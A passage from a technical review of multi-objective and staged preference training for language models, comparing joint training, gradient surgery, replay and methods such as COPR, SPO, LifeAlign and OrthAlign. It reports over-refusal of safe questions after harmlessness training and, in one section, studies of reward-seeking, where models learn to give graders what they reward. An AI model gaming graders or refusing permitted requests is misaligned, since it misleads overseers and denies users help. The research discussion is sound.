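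Changing the proportions in joint training did not solve the problem either. Cai and colleagues tried mixtures with 10%, 50% and 90% maths. Maths scores rose with the share of maths, but even the 90% mixture scored lower than maths-only training, and chat scores followed no simple pattern.

### The best order depends on the model

The advice to train chat first fails on Llama, according to the researchers' own results:

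| Training of Llama | Maths | Chat | Average of all 11 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, then chat | 32.1 | 31.0 | 27.9 |
| Chat, then maths | 36.0 | −0.1 | 21.5 |
| Both in the same batches | 34.1 | 23.4 | 25.9 |

A Llama model trained only on chat scored 29.2, so the later maths stage erased the equivalent of the whole gain from chat training. Most of the loss was on WildBench, where a judge compares the model's answers with GPT-4's. The score there fell from 35.6 with chat training alone to −35.0 when maths followed. Creative writing fell less, from 36.3 to 28.3. Training on maths first left Llama slightly better at chat than training on chat alone, so starting with maths had not made the model rigid.

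On Qwen, the average over all 11 tests was 42.0 with chat first, 39.7 with maths first and 40.4 with mixed batches. Joint training scored between the two orders on both models, so it is a reasonable hedge for a developer who cannot test both orders.

Adding instruction following as a last stage produced an even larger difference. On Qwen, training on chat, then maths, then instruction following gave a maths score of 59.9, while swapping the first two stages gave 0.9. The second model probably retained its maths ability, because it scored higher than the first on tests of general knowledge and logic (35.3 against 30.4). It more likely stopped presenting answers in the expected format. In early experiments, Cai and colleagues saw maths scores collapse during chat training unless the maths stage had strictly enforced a format. Reading some of the answers would help a developer tell a formatting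 problem from forgetting.

### Gradient surgery

Joint training has an advantage that stages lack: the gradients for all the domains are available at every update, so the developer can look for conflict and remove some of it. Gradient surgery does this with a projection. Suppose that two tasks have the gradients

$$g_1 = (3, 0), \qquad g_2 = (-0.6, 0.8)$$

Plain joint training adds the two gradients, which gives (2.4, 0.8). The dot product of this sum with *g*<sub>1</sub> is 7.2 and with *g*<sub>2</sub> is −0.8. A negative product means that a small step raises that task's loss, so the update helps task 1 and hurts task 2. Task 1 has more influence on the sum because its gradient is three times as long.

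Surgery changes the update as follows:

1. Check for conflict. The dot product *g*<sub>1</sub> · *g*<sub>2</sub> is −1.8. Because it is negative, the tasks conflict. If it were zero or positive, surgery would leave both gradients alone.
2. Remove from *g*<sub>1</sub> the part that opposes *g*<sub>2</sub>. The squared length of *g*<sub>2</sub> is 1, so the result is (3, 0) + 1.8 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (1.92, 1.44).
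3. Remove from *g*<sub>2</sub> the part that opposes the original *g*<sub>1</sub>. The squared length of *g*<sub>1</sub> is 9, so the result is (−0.6, 0.8) + 0.2 × (3, 0) = (0, 0.8).
4. Add the two results to get (1.92, 2.24).

The new update has a dot product of 5.76 with *g*<sub>1</sub> and 0.64 with *g*<sub>2</sub>, so both losses fall. Task 1 gives up a fifth of its progress, and task 2 improves instead of getting worse. For any two conflicting gradients at an angle θ, the dot product of the new update with each one is

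$$g_i \cdot g_{\text{new}} = \|g_i\|^2 \sin^2\theta$$

This is never negative, and it shrinks to zero as the gradients become exactly opposite, at which point surgery cancels the whole update. The method can therefore find changes that suit both tasks, but not when their gradients are directly opposed. It would barely alter nearly perpendicular gradients like those Bhandari and colleagues measured in staged DPO.

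The guarantee holds only for two tasks, with small steps and accurate gradients. With three, the algorithm projects each gradient against the others in random order, and a later projection can bring back a conflict that an earlier one removed.

Cai and colleagues apply surgery separately to each module of the network, such as the attention or feed-forward part of one layer. Suppose the dot product of two tasks' gradients is +2 in one module and −1 in another. The total is +1, so surgery on the whole model would detect no conflict, while per-module surgery would correct the second module. If the values were −2 and +1, whole-model surgery would also alter the module where the tasks agreed. The extra computation takes only about 163 seconds in a 30-hour run, but the method requires storing a separate gradient for each task.

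The table gives averages over the 11 tests. The runs with two domains used maths and chat, and those with three added instruction following.

| Method | Llama, two domains | Qwen, two domains | Llama, three domains | Qwen, three domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mixing | 25.9 | 40.4 | 27.3 | 44.6 |
| Whole-model surgery | 30.1 | 44.2 | 30.3 | 43.0 |
| Per-module surgery | 30.2 | 44.9 | 32.6 | 45.0 |

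With two domains, surgery scored about four points higher than plain mixing, and nearly all of that gain came from the ordinary whole-model version. Applying surgery separately to each module added only 0.1 points on Llama and 0.7 on Qwen. On Llama, it mainly improved chat at the expense of maths, raising chat from 28.5 to 32.8 and lowering maths from 37.3 to 33.5. With three domains, the per-module version scored about two points higher than the whole-model version.

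The gain from per-module surgery on Qwen looks fragile. With two domains, about two-thirds of it comes from one chat test, AlpacaEval, where plain mixing scored only 26.2, compared with 57.2 for chat-only training. With instruction-following data added, plain mixing's chat average rose from 38.0 to 49.3 and the gain from surgery fell to 0.4 points. Either the new data helped chat a great deal or the two-domain mixing run was unusually poor, and one score per method is not enough to tell which. The Llama results are more convincing because the gain with three domains is similar to or larger than the gain with two.

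### Five stages with little forgetting

Wang and colleagues report much better results from training in stages. They fine-tuned Qwen3 base models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on example answers from many domains, then ran the five stages from human preferences to software engineering. The table shows the scores through these stages for the 8-billion-parameter model that can either answer at once or reason first. Bold marks the score right after the stage that targeted it.

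| After the stage for | Chat (ArenaHard) | Instructions (IFEval) | Maths (AIME 2025) | Coding (LiveCodeBench v6) | Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 70.0 | 70.8 | 72.8 | 56.7 | 26.1 |
| Human preferences | **90.1** | 50.1 | 75.0 | 67.2 | 28.2 |
| Instruction following | 88.0 | **90.4** | 75.2 | 66.7 | 28.3 |
| Mathematics | 87.0 | 92.1 | **81.9** | 67.4 | 30.6 |
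| Competitive programming | 87.8 | 90.7 | 80.5 | **71.5** | 31.6 |
| Software engineering | 87.9 | 90.2 | 80.1 | 71.1 | **37.2** |

Between each task's own stage and the end of training, scores fell by 2.2 points for chat, 0.2 for instruction following, 1.8 for maths and 0.4 for coding, an average of just over one point.

Training moves from general behaviour to specialised skills, so that general training cannot overwrite a specialised skill learned earlier. Preference training comes first because it makes answers shorter and less repetitive, which helps the model finish its reasoning within the length limit. It raised the coding score by 10.5 points without using any coding prompts, while the coding stage added 4.1 points. Wang and colleagues had earlier tried training on maths and code before preferences. They found that maths training started from a higher score and needed fewer steps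 when it followed preference training. Maths comes before code because it strengthens general reasoning and makes later training more stable.

Preference training conflicted with instruction following, cutting the IFEval score by 12 to 21 points across three models. Wang and colleagues blame overlap between the training and test prompts, and a reward model that favours qualities at odds with strict constraints. Instruction training then lowered ArenaHard by 2 to 4 points. A bad summary can get full marks from a checker that only counts words, as long as it is short enough. Reversing the two stages gave "much worse results", so order mattered most where the rewards disagreed.

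To limit the damage, the researchers trained the 8-billion model's instruction following only in the mode that answers at once. For models that always reason first, they combined the two rewards:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + \sigma(z) & \text{if the response meets the constraints} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here *z* is the reward model's score, normalised across the responses to the same prompt, and σ maps it to the range from 0 to 1. A compliant response gets a reward of 1.73 if its score is one standard deviation above average and 1.27 if it is one below. Any response that breaks a constraint gets zero. Quality therefore affects the reward only when a response meets every constraint. This is joint training on two rewards inside a staged pipeline, so a developer can use both approaches in one model.

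Wang and colleagues' tables compare each stage with the one before it. They show little forgetting, but not that training in stages works better than joint training on the same data.

### A comparison of stages and mixing

In *Falcon-H1R*, Chaabane, Khanna and colleagues (2026) made that comparison for maths and code, using a 7-billion-parameter model from the Technology Innovation Institute. They trained each version until it stopped improving and recorded its best result.

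| Training | Maths (AIME 2025) | Coding (LiveCodeBench v6) | Science (GPQA-Diamond) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 79.6 | 64.6 | 60.4 |
| Code only | 79.2 | 70.8 | 59.7 |
| Maths only | 83.1 | 68.6 | 61.3 |
| Maths, then code | 82.1 | 69.6 | 62.2 |
| Both in the same batches | 79.7 | 67.1 | 61.4 |

Training in stages scored 0.8 to 2.5 points higher than mixed training on all three tests, and the code stage lowered the maths score by only one point. A second stage also let the researchers reassess their data. After maths training, the model could solve many coding problems that had been too hard for it before.

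The advantage is small for tests of this size. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so each is worth more than three points. The staged run also used more computing power. Maths training alone averaged 71.0, nearly matching the 71.3 for maths followed by code. For the released model, Chaabane and colleagues chose a single maths stage because adding code lowered the average over a wider range of tests. Programs checked the answers in both domains, so the experiment provides little evidence about conflicting human preferences.

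### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement between Cai's and Wang's teams comes from the results on Llama. Qwen lost 6.9 points on chat in Cai and colleagues' maths stage, and NVIDIA's three models, also from the Qwen family, lost between 2.2 and 4.1 over four later stages. The tests differ, but these losses are all far smaller than the 29 points that Llama lost.

One likely reason is how much the model had to learn in the later stage, since a stage that changes a model less is less likely to disturb its earlier behaviour. Maths training after chat raised Llama's maths score from 5.0 to 36.0, but Qwen's only from 54.8 to 60.4. In NVIDIA's pipeline, the large changes came early. Preference training added 20 points to its own test and instruction training added 40, but no later stage added more than seven to the 8-billion-parameter model's scores in the table. All three cases fit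 this explanation, but that is a small sample, and some of Llama's gain may have come from learning the answer format.

The starting models also differed. Before any reinforcement learning, NVIDIA's had learned from example conversations and scored 70 on ArenaHard. Cai and colleagues started with base models, which had to learn chat behaviour through reinforcement learning. Behaviour learned in a short stage may be easier to erase. The amount of later training doesn't explain the difference in results, because NVIDIA's stages were generally longer than Cai and colleagues', which had roughly 240 updates each.

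Wang and colleagues also argue that reinforcement learning reduces forgetting. The model trains on responses it writes itself, so its old habits keep appearing and persist if they still earn rewards. The model is also trained to earn a high reward rather than to imitate an exact text, which leaves useful behaviour in place. These properties may help, but they cannot be enough to prevent forgetting, because Cai and colleagues used reinforcement learning too. A maths stage contains no chat prompts, so the model gets no practice at chat even if it trains on its own responses.

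Keeping the prompts for different objectives separate is a more specific safeguard. NVIDIA's team removed maths and programming prompts from preference training after finding that leaving maths in lowered the AIME 2025 score by two points. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds*, a conceptual essay, proposes that the effect of alternating between objectives depends partly on whether the model can tell the training environments apart. This is consistent with the one serious conflict in NVIDIA's pipeline, where the prompts for preferences and instructions overlapped. It does not explain the forgetting on Llama, since maths problems rarely look like ordinary chat and the model could probably tell them apart.

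Entropy depends on training settings as well as on the domain. Cai and colleagues saw it fall during maths training, but Wang and colleagues used maths and code training at a temperature of 1.0 to restore entropy that instruction training had reduced. So a developer should measure entropy rather than assume that a maths stage will lower it.

### Varied training and reward-seeking

Training on many domains may also affect what a model learns to aim for. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) presents a mathematical framework for why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as working out what the grader rewards and providing it.

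If a model gets 1,000 updates on one task, all 1,000 could reinforce a habit that is useful only for that task. If the updates are split equally across ten tasks, only 100 reinforce each specialised habit, while all 1,000 can still reinforce a strategy that earns rewards on every task. *Physics of RL*, an earlier post, reached a similar hypothesis using a toy model in which enough variety could make reward-seeking dominate even when it was very rare at the start.

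Experiments on whether reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking have had conflicting results. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that reward-seeking can grow during training, after testing versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Neither experiment compared joint with staged training. The possibility of reward-seeking is a reason to test any model trained on many rewards with prompts where the grader would reward something other than what the user wants. It is not a clear argument for training in stages, because a five-stage pipeline also exposes a model to varied rewards.

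### Choosing an approach

A developer with several preference sets could proceed as follows:

1. Check what is available. If the earlier data or rewards are missing, or a new set will arrive later, some staging is unavoidable.
2. Otherwise, run short trials from the same starting model and with the same computing budget: one on each set alone, one on the mixture, and one in each order. With more than three sets, test only the orders of pairs that seem to conflict.
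3. Repeat at least one trial to see how much scores vary by chance. If the mixture comes within that range of the single-set results, train jointly.
4. If the mixture falls short, measure the gradients on large batches. Clear opposition is a reason to try whole-model surgery, then the per-module version. If the gradients are nearly perpendicular, surgery will do little, and changing the proportions or using stages is a better next step.
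5. If stages do better, use the order that won in the trials. Without trials, put the set that will change the model most first, and keep later stages short. This rule is only a tentative guess from the Qwen, Llama and NVIDIA results.
6. Test every set several times within each stage, and save the model each time. If an earlier score falls too far, return to the last acceptable version.

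## Keeping earlier preferences while adding new ones

A developer who has to train in stages can limit forgetting by holding something fixed while the model learns the new preferences. What to hold fixed depends partly on what the developer still has from earlier stages.

| What stays fixed | What the developer needs | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Some earlier preference pairs | Replay |
| Outputs | Earlier models, or the probabilities they gave to certain responses | CPPO, COPR, Sequential Preference Optimization |
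| Weights | The earlier weights, often with an estimate of how much each one matters | Elastic weight consolidation |
| Directions of change | The weight changes from earlier stages | OrthAlign |

Many methods combine these. COPR stores some data as well as outputs, and LifeAlign combines replay with limits on the directions of change.

### Replay

Replay, which mixes stored pairs from earlier stages into later training, works with any training method and is hard to outperform. In the six-task sequence that Li and colleagues used to test LifeAlign, replay reduced forgetting and raised the final average from 22.3 to 32.2. No other existing method they tried for training in stages reached 27.

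When replay is combined with DPO, training repeatedly on the same stored pairs keeps widening the gap between the chosen and rejected responses, because DPO's loss keeps falling as that gap grows. While testing COPR, Zhang and colleagues found that the gap on stored pairs grew substantially and the model's writing became less varied. On a measure of how many two-word sequences are distinct, DPO with replay scored 0.42, compared with 0.69 for human writing.

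### Holding outputs steady

Some methods constrain the probabilities that the model gives to particular responses. An early example for reinforcement learning is *CPPO* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2024). The model generates a batch of responses, and a reward model scores them. CPPO then sorts the responses by whether their reward and their probability under the model are high or low, meaning a set number of standard deviations above or below the average.

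Each response gets two weights. The learning weight controls how much the response's reward changes the policy. The retention weight controls the strength of a penalty on the squared difference between the response's log-probabilities under the new and previous policies.

| Kind of response | Probability | Reward | Learning weight | Retention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-performance | High | High | Raised | Raised |
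| Overfitting | High | Low | Raised | Lowered |
| High-variance | Low | High | Raised | Lowered |
| Noisy | Low | Low | Lowered | Lowered |
| Normal | At least one is neither high nor low | | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Training should preserve the good responses that the model already tends to give, but it should lower the probability of the bad ones rather than hold it steady.

Researchers tested CPPO, a modification of the standard PPO algorithm, by training a small GPT-2 model to summarise Reddit posts about relationships, then posts from other forums, without access to the earlier data. CPPO's final summaries averaged 3.21 on a separate reward model, compared with 2.61 for PPO's. During the second stage, CPPO's score on relationship posts rose by 0.16, while PPO's fell by 0.08.

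Most of CPPO's lead had little to do with forgetting, though. It was already ahead by 3.18 to 2.63 after the first stage, when the model had no earlier preferences to lose. Both stages used the same standard for a good summary. In a later test by Zhang and colleagues with more varied tasks (dialogue, summaries and film reviews), CPPO did worse than DPO with replay, averaging 0.742 against 0.758.

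COPR, from an overlapping team, avoids reinforcement learning. The first version appeared in 2023 and had four steps:

1. Turn the human ranking of the responses to each prompt into evenly spaced rewards. With two responses, the chosen one gets +0.5 and the rejected one −0.5.
2. Calculate a target probability for each response, relative to the others in the ranking.
3. Train the model to match the targets.
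4. Keep 1% of the examples from each task, and penalise the model in later stages for moving away from their targets.

The target multiplies each response's probability under the previous policy by the exponential of its reward *A*, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$P^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{prev}}(y\mid x)\,\exp(A(y)/\beta)}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{prev}}(y'\mid x)\,\exp(A(y')/\beta)}$$

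If two responses were equally likely under the previous policy and β is 1, the chosen response has a target probability of 73%. Training moves the model towards 73% from either side, so, unlike DPO, it does not widen the gap between the two responses indefinitely.

Zhang and colleagues reported that, with the same 1% replay, this version of COPR averaged 0.863 and DPO averaged 0.848. Backward transfer was +0.006 for COPR and −0.026 for DPO. Retention depended on the choice of rewards. When the researchers drew them from a bell curve instead of spacing them evenly, COPR still averaged 0.855, but its backward transfer fell to −0.021.

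The version published in 2025 adjusts the penalty during training, increasing it whenever the model is further from its stored targets than it was at the start of the stage. Zhang and colleagues reported an average of 0.778 for this version and 0.758 for DPO with 5% replay. The individual scores they reported for reinforcement learning on all the old and new data together average 0.786. The setup had changed, so these scores are not comparable with the earlier ones. COPR's average fell to 0.752 when the researchers replaced the output penalty with ordinary replay, and to 0.712 when they used neither, so the stored outputs helped beyond the stored examples themselves.

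Sequential Preference Optimization, or SPO, needs no earlier data. Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Preference Optimization*, use the earlier models to estimate what the old preference would say about each new pair. For a second stage, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta\,\phi_2 - \alpha\beta\,\phi_1\right)\right]$$

Here φ<sub>1</sub> is how far the first stage shifted the model towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one, measured in log-probability. φ<sub>2</sub> is the same shift during the current stage, and α sets the importance of the old preference.

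Suppose the new labels imply a reward gap of 1 in favour of the chosen response, but the first stage moved the implicit rewards by 4 in favour of the rejected response. With α at 0.1, the best second-stage gap is 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.6. If the first stage had instead favoured the chosen response by 4, the best gap would be 1.4. The model therefore learns more from pairs where the old and new preferences agree than from pairs where they conflict.

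Lou and colleagues trained Llama 2 models on helpfulness and then on harmlessness. They altered the PKU-SafeRLHF data to increase the conflict between the two, for example with safe but unhelpful refusals. They used GPT-4 to compare SPO's answers with those from plain staged DPO.

| Test | SPO's win rate, 7B model | SPO's win rate, 13B model |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, HH-RLHF | 81.5% | 81.5% |
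| Helpfulness, AlpacaEval | 78.0% | 81.5% |
| Harmlessness, HH-RLHF | 41.9% | 57.5% |
| Harmlessness, PKU-SafeRLHF | 40.5% | 54.3% |

Compared with plain DPO, SPO preserved much more of the 7-billion-parameter model's helpfulness but left it less harmless. The larger model did better on both measures with SPO, partly because plain DPO had made it give extremely simple, safe answers. In another test with 7-billion-parameter models, the one trained with plain DPO refused 62.5% of safe questions after one pass through the harmlessness data, while the one trained with SPO refused none.

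A small α produced most of the gain in helpfulness. Raising α from 0 to 0.05 increased a reward model's helpfulness score from 1.42 to 6.53 and lowered the harmlessness score from 2.29 to 1.30. Raising it further to 0.7 added only 0.6 to helpfulness and lowered harmlessness to −1.42.

An important limit of SPO is that it protects the old preference only on the new prompts. This worked here because the same prompts had labels for both qualities. If a developer adds coding preferences to a model trained on medical chats, how the old model ranks two code samples is a poor indication of how it responds to patients.

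### Limiting changes to the weights

Elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, allows the model to change but makes it costly to change the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\left(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{old}}\right)^2$$

*F*<sub>i</sub> estimates the importance of weight *i*, based on how strongly the model's earlier predictions depended on it. If one weight is a hundred times as important as another, moving it the same distance incurs a penalty a hundred times as large.

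In Li and colleagues' tests, EWC reduced forgetting about half as much as replay did and made the last task harder to learn. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the model's answers scored 17.9 for word overlap with the reference answers under EWC and 44.3 under plain staged training.

A stricter approach is to keep the model's weights fixed and train only a small addition. L2P learns a pool of short prompts, made of numbers instead of words, and selects a few of them for each input. As described earlier, it forgot nothing on average because it had learned so little. On TruthfulQA, an AI judge gave it 28.4 out of 100, compared with 66.9 for plain staged training.

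### LifeAlign

LifeAlign, which Li and colleagues published at the AAAI conference in 2026, adds a modified DPO loss and a clean-up of the weight changes to replay. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on six tasks in this order:

1. Capybara-Preferences, for following instructions
2. HC3, for answering questions as well as a human writer
3. The harmless part of HH-RLHF
4. The helpful part of HH-RLHF
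5. Safe-RLHF, for safe answers
6. TruthfulQA, for factual accuracy

For each task, the model made three passes through the data to imitate good answers and three to learn preferences.

**The loss.** With *r* as the difference between the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses, DPO's loss is −log σ(*r*). LifeAlign multiplies it by a gate that shrinks as the model becomes more confident in the right answer:

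$$\mathcal{L} = -\left(1-\sigma(r)\right)^2 \log \sigma(r)$$

Differentiating both losses with respect to *r* shows how hard each pair pushes on the model. LifeAlign's gradient, as a multiple of DPO's, is

$$\left(1-\sigma(r)\right)^2 - 2\,\sigma(r)\left(1-\sigma(r)\right)\log\sigma(r)$$

| *r* | Gate | Size of DPO's gradient | Size of LifeAlign's gradient | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 1.08 | 1.22 |
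| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.005 | 0.04 |

A pair that the model ranks wrongly produces a somewhat larger gradient than under DPO, while a pair that it has learned well has almost no effect. The gradient can exceed DPO's even though the gate is below 1, because raising *r* also shrinks the gate. Li and colleagues describe the loss as nearly identical to DPO's when *r* is zero or below, but at zero the gradient is only 60% as large.

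The gate can recognise a well-learned old pair only if the reference model dates from before the model learned it. If the developer resets the reference at each stage, every pair starts at *r* = 0 and the gate treats old and new pairs alike.

LifeAlign keeps a buffer of preference pairs from earlier tasks and shuffles them into the new task's data. After each task, it adds a random 20% of that task's pairs to the buffer and drops the oldest pairs if the buffer is full.

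**The weight changes.** The model trains through a low-rank adapter. After each task, LifeAlign edits the adapter's changes before making them permanent:

1. Remove noise. Singular value decomposition splits a matrix of changes into separate patterns and gives each a singular value that measures its size. LifeAlign keeps the fewest patterns that account for 90% of the total of the squared values. If the values are 10, 4, 3 and 1, their squares are 100, 16, 9 and 1, so the two largest patterns account for 92% and the others are dropped.
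2. Find the overlap with earlier tasks. LifeAlign splits the remaining change into a part that lies in the directions of earlier changes and a part perpendicular to them.
3. Halve the overlapping part, keep the perpendicular part whole, and add the result to the model. LifeAlign also stores the result for use in later stages.

In two dimensions, suppose earlier training moved the weights along (1, 0) and the new change is (−0.6, 0.8). The overlapping part is (−0.6, 0) and the perpendicular part is (0, 0.8). Halving the overlapping part and keeping all of the perpendicular part gives an edited change of (−0.3, 0.8).

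The table gives the results for the main methods, averaged over three measures of quality.

| Method | Final average | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain staged training | 22.34 | −13.36 |
| L2P | 18.81 | +1.85 |
| CPPO | 25.89 | −8.40 |
| EWC | 26.09 | −8.75 |
| Replay | 32.22 | −4.46 |
| LifeAlign | 37.67 | +0.91 |
| A separate model for each task | 36.94 | – |
| Joint training | 38.00 | – |

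Joint training still scored slightly higher than LifeAlign, 38.00 to 37.67. That gap is uncertain, because joint training's scores on the individual tasks average 37.46, not 38.00. LifeAlign therefore roughly matched training on all the data mixed together, so it is most useful when the data can't be mixed.

Li and colleagues also tested LifeAlign's parts separately, with replay in every version:

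| Version | Final average | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO loss, unedited weight changes | 31.63 | −4.98 |
| New loss only | 34.50 | −2.49 |
| Edited weight changes only | 36.21 | −0.41 |
| Both | 37.66 | +0.91 |

Editing the weight changes helped more than the new loss, but this comparison does not show how much of the gain came from noise removal and how much from projection. Task order mattered little for LifeAlign. With the order reversed, its backward transfer on the AI judge's scores was +0.51, compared with −3.41 for replay and −5.64 for CPPO.

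The choice of model mattered more. LifeAlign beat replay in the final average by 5.5 points on Qwen, but by only 1.4 on Mistral 7B and 1.8 on Llama 3.1 8B. On Llama, replay alone had a backward transfer of just −0.6. Much of LifeAlign's advantage in the main table may therefore reflect how badly replay did on Qwen.

The measures are another weakness. Two of the three, BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L, count words and phrases shared with a reference answer, so a good answer in different words can score badly. The third is a rating from a DeepSeek model, which also sees the reference answer. On the harmless part of HH-RLHF, joint training scored 5.3 on BLEU-4 and LifeAlign 21.0, but the DeepSeek ratings were much closer, at 50.2 and 54.4. None of the three measures shows whether the model still favours the chosen response in a new preference pair.

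### OrthAlign

Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *OrthAlign*, restrict the directions of change during training instead of editing them afterwards. They first train the model on one preference, such as harmlessness, and use singular value decomposition to find the directions in which the weights changed most. Later training may use only the remaining directions. If the columns of *Û* are the allowed directions, each gradient *G* for the new preference becomes

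$$G' = \hat{U}\hat{U}^{\top} G$$

The developer has to decide how many directions later training may change. A direction that harmlessness training barely used can start to affect safety once later training changes it. OrthAlign tests for this by enlarging the weakest directions to the average size of the strongest ones and measuring how much a safety reward changes. It then allows as many directions as possible while keeping the change in reward within a set tolerance.

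Lin and colleagues trained Llama 3 on harmlessness, helpfulness and truthfulness in turn. These are the final scores when the helpfulness and truthfulness data came from UltraFeedback. RS-DPO was the strongest of the existing methods.

| Method | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 46.7 | 50.0 | 53.4 |
| DPO | 52.7 | 70.9 | 67.0 |
| SPO | 58.4 | 71.1 | 64.2 |
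| RS-DPO | 80.6 | 71.9 | 63.9 |
| OrthAlign | 87.3 | 71.6 | 66.6 |

Models trained with OrthAlign were far more harmless than those trained with DPO and about equal on the other two qualities. In a test with two preferences, adding the projection to DPO raised harmlessness from 71.2% to 93.8% and helpfulness from 60.2% to 65.7%. The gain in helpfulness is surprising, because the projection's restriction should make helpfulness harder to learn. Perhaps the projection also prevents overfitting.

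Allowing more directions mostly made the model less safe. Harmlessness fell from 93.8% with 12 directions to 81.3% with 26, while helpfulness stayed between 63.6% and 65.8% with 14 or more. Lin and colleagues averaged five runs for each setting, so this pattern is more reliable than most single-run results in this field.

The harmlessness test, AdvBench, consists of openly harmful requests, so a model can improve its score by refusing more often. A test with innocent questions that sound dangerous would show whether models trained with OrthAlign refuse too often. The main results also omit harmlessness scores from just after the harmlessness stage, so they do not show how much harmlessness each model lost in later training.

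### Do perpendicular updates protect earlier preferences?

OrthAlign's theory gives a partial reason to expect protection. Suppose that the gradient of a safety loss lies entirely within the protected directions. A small step Δθ outside them then has no first-order effect on the loss, and the remaining effect is at most

$$\Delta L_{\text{safety}} \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lambda_{k+1}\,\|\Delta\theta\|^2$$

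where λ<sub>k+1</sub> is the largest curvature of the loss outside the protected directions. (The paper states the bound for a safety score, but it limits damage only when applied to a loss.) In the theory, the protected directions are those to which safety is most sensitive. In practice, OrthAlign protects the directions in which safety training moved the weights most. The two may differ, because a large change to the weights can have little effect on behaviour, and a small one can have a large effect.

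Experiments also give reasons to doubt that keeping updates perpendicular prevents forgetting. In Bhandari and colleagues' staged DPO runs, the gradients of the two preference sets were nearly perpendicular, yet five of the eight runs showed forgetting. Noise in the measurements may have hidden some opposition between the gradients. But in Li and colleagues' study, O-LoRA, which trains each task's adapter to be perpendicular to earlier ones, had the worst backward transfer of any method on the AI judge's scores, at −18.3.

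A small example shows how perpendicular changes can still interfere. Suppose two stages make these changes to one layer of a model:

$$\Delta W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The two changes are perpendicular and affect different outputs of the layer. But an old prompt that enters the layer as (1, 0) gets an added output of (1, 0) after the first stage and (1, 1) after the second. Later layers then receive a different input, so the model's answer may change. Both LifeAlign and OrthAlign would allow the second change in full. To protect this prompt, the second change would have to add nothing to the output when the input is (1, 0). Checking for this requires earlier prompts or a record of the layer inputs they produce.

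Projection can also remove part of a useful change. In the LifeAlign example, a new change of (0.6, 0.8) would have agreed with the earlier training, but LifeAlign would still have halved the shared part. On UltraFeedback, training on instruction following improved honesty as much as training on honesty did, and a strict projection might have blocked some of that gain. Gradient surgery in joint training avoids this problem by acting only when two gradients conflict.

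Li and colleagues' tuning supports a partial projection, since LifeAlign did best when it kept half of the overlapping part and worse when it kept all or none of it. But it is unclear how much overlap there was to remove. The highest run average that Bhandari and colleagues measured for the cosine between gradients was 0.028. If a new weight change had that cosine with one earlier change, halving the shared part would alter the new change by only 1.4% of its length. Most of LifeAlign's benefit would then have to come from noise removal, which also makes the changes smaller. Measuring the angles between completed weight changes would help settle how much they overlap.

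### Choosing the new preference data

Developers can also reduce the damage by leaving out some of the new preference pairs. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (Kim, Lian and colleagues, 2026) examines which pairs cause the alignment tax, the loss of general abilities such as reasoning, coding and mathematics. Its method, BALIGN, combines three risk scores and drops the riskiest pairs before DPO.

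- **Reference margin.** This is the per-token margin between the two responses before training. If the model already strongly favours the chosen response, the pair teaches it little. If it strongly favours the rejected one, learning the pair requires a large change.
- **Length difference.** DPO adds up log-probabilities over whole responses, so length alone can create a margin. If training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.01 in a chosen response of 300 tokens and a rejected one of 100, the margin grows by 3 − 1 = 2, although the model has not come to prefer either response per token.
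- **Similarity to general data.** BALIGN compares the words in each pair with those in general training data, giving more weight to distinctive words. Kim and colleagues argue that pairs with unusual vocabulary affect different weights and so interfere less.

The researchers tested each score by sorting the pairs into groups by risk and training on one group at a time. When they grouped pairs by reference margin, general ability fell by 0.08 points in the lowest-risk group and 0.84 in the fourth, while accuracy on preferences rose by 3.33 points in both. Training on low-risk pairs could therefore avoid much of the loss without reducing the gain in preference accuracy. Grouping by length gave a less regular pattern, with losses of 0.38, 0.82, 1.77 and 1.35 points across the first four groups. Similarity did not predict the loss of ability well, but the gain in preference accuracy fell from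 3.80 points in the lowest-risk group to 2.61 in the fourth. Kim and colleagues report that combining the scores preserves general abilities without reducing the gains from alignment.

This work measures general abilities, so it is only indirect evidence about whether a model keeps earlier preferences. A developer could adapt the similarity score by comparing new pairs with an earlier preference set. The reference margin needs more care because if a model strongly favours answering dangerous requests, the pairs that teach it to refuse will have large negative margins, and a filter could remove the examples the developer needs most.

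### What to try first

If the earlier data is still available and retraining is affordable, joint training is the method that others need to outperform. Otherwise, replay is the best starting point, because it is simple and did better than most specialised methods in Li and colleagues' tests. The studies stored or replayed between 1% and 20% of the data, so a developer could start with about 5% and increase it if forgetting continues. It also helps to record the log-probabilities that the model gives to both responses in each stored pair at the end of each stage, because they take up very little space and make it possible to add an output penalty later.

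SPO is a reasonable choice when the old pairs are gone but the old models remain, and the new prompts resemble the old ones. An α of 0.05 to 0.1 worked well in Lou and colleagues' experiments. Projection is better used with replay than in place of it, and the developer should compare it with replay alone on the same model.

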